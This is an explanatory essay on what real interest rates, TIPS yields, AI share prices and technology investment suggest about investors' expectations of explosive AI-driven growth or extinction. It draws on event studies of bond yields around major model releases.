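People who answer surveys lose nothing by being wrong, but investors lose money. Chow and his coauthors therefore looked for signs of both beliefs in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In its simplest form, the rule is

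r = ρ + δ + γ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. As in Jones's models, γ is risk aversion. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, but separating the two makes the difficulty easier to see.

With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. But growth of 2% with a 28% yearly chance of extinction would also give 31%, so a high rate could mean that investors expect either rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

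The rate rises much less if investors consider these outcomes possible but unlikely. The table applies the same assumptions to a bond that pays out in ten years. If neither outcome occurs, growth is 2%.

| Probability | Real rate if the event is ten years of 30% growth | Real rate if the event is extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
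| 50% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

The two columns are nearly the same because the bond is worth little in either case. After ten years of 30% growth, people are 14 times as rich, so another dollar matters a fourteenth as much to them as it does now. After extinction, nobody can spend the payout. A real rate of 3% is strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within ten years, but the table shows that a 10% chance of it would add only one percentage point to the rate.

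### Real rates in December 2026

The United States sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields show real interest rates directly. At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year real rates were both 1.6%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in a forum essay that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were making an enormous mistake. By 6 December 2026, the ten-year rate had reached 2.95% (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

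If AI explained the whole rise, the formula would imply that investors who had previously ignored both possibilities now saw about a 14% chance of ten years of explosive growth, or about a 12% chance of extinction within ten years. There are more ordinary explanations, such as heavy corporate borrowing to build data centres, which can push up rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September came from real rates, but not why real rates rose.

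The ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between November 6 and 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That month, investors also sold AI shares and worried about an economic slowdown. This is a rough test of whether hopes of AI-driven growth were setting real rates, because if they were, real rates should have fallen. A Chinese market report, 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), points instead to falling inflation expectations and to central banks that seemed readier to raise rates.

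### Falling yields around new AI models

Studying bond yields around particular dates should make it easier to isolate the effect of AI news. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi study American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had become more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction.

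Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed around each one on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. The forecast arrival of general AI moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases where it moved closer. To see whether this was luck, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. Falls this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time within 15 trading days either side of a release, and 4% of the time within 30. A second test, which allows for labs reacting to one another's releases, gives 3% and 12%, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming.

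In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the calculation sets γ at 2. An extreme outcome here means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

The totals over 30 releases are hard to believe. Investors would have had to cut their forecast of yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the usual 2%. Otherwise, before ChatGPT appeared, they must have put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9% or more a year, or about 25% over ten years, and then stopped worrying about it as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

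AI could make many savers poorer even as the economy grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces Caleb Maresca's abstract describing a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. People who own shares in AI gain, while those who depend on wages may expect to lose that income and buy safe bonds for protection. If so, low rates could accompany explosive growth, contrary to the formula's prediction.

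Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue instead, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth makes government bonds safer because it raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more. But the cost of insuring against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

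Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields rise after companies release open models, which anyone can download, and fall after they release closed models, which can't be downloaded. The two effects could largely cancel out in the overall level of rates.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changing odds of extinction alone could explain bond price movements around AI model releases. They compared ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day. Both would become worthless after extinction, so a change in the odds of extinction alone should not alter the ratio of their prices. For long-dated bonds, the ratio did change around releases, so changing odds of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, though they could be part of it.

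### High share prices as insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. AI shares are very expensive, which looks like a bet on growth, but faster expected growth does not always raise share prices relative to dividends. In a standard formula, the price of the whole stock market is its yearly dividend divided by r − g. Under the interest-rate rule, r − g equals ρ + δ + (γ − 1)·g. If γ is 1, faster growth has no effect on the price-dividend ratio. If γ is 2 and there is no extinction risk, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 4% lowers the ratio from 33 to 20, because higher interest rates outweigh the larger future dividends.

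AI companies' shares could still rise relative to others, perhaps partly because investors fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote mostly from an economist's outline, describes investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI. Its main example is a sudden advance that raises total consumption by half but halves the fraction that goes to ordinary households, leaving them 25% poorer. AI companies do well in that event, so their shares are valuable protection.

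If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of these events also killed everyone, the ratios would be 20.5 and 12, because AI shares provide no insurance against events that kill their owners. High prices for AI shares are therefore compatible with expecting AI to make most people poorer, and more fear of extinction would reduce the premium on AI shares.

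Company spending is a more direct sign of what AI firms expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. Forecasters expected that figure to double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The paper's model can explain spending on this scale only with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. But a firm competing for those profits might invest heavily even if its leaders feared extinction.

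### Who could trade on a forecast of extinction

Prices could also fail to reflect these beliefs because the people who hold them own too little wealth. Chow and his coauthors describe asset prices as a rough average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people with 5% of all wealth put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%, and everyone else puts it at zero, the weighted average is 2.5%. That would raise the ten-year real rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is less than the rate moved for other reasons in ten days of November.

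In principle, a few well-informed traders could correct the price by betting that rates will rise. If the real rate rose from 3% to 4%, a ten-year bond would lose about 9% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. But this would require other investors to change their minds while markets were still working. A trader who was right about extinction but never convinced anyone else would collect nothing, whereas both sides in Moll's bet on explosive growth can expect the loser to pay.

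To profit from that belief, someone who expects extinction has to borrow money beforehand. A $1,000 loan at a real rate of 3% grows to $1,344 after ten years, and a borrower who puts the chance of extinction at 50% expects to repay half of that on average. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, many people would rather plan for the future in which they survive, and a borrower who turned out to be wrong would be much poorer in old age.

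Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues report that families in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings concern individual deaths, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to the risk that everyone will die.

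Catastrophes that leave survivors could have the opposite effect and lower interest rates, because a person who expects a war or a collapse in wages has a reason to save more. So may someone who expects AI to take away people's income and influence without killing them. Existential risk includes that outcome if it is permanent, so some investors who feared an AI catastrophe would push rates up, while others would push them down.
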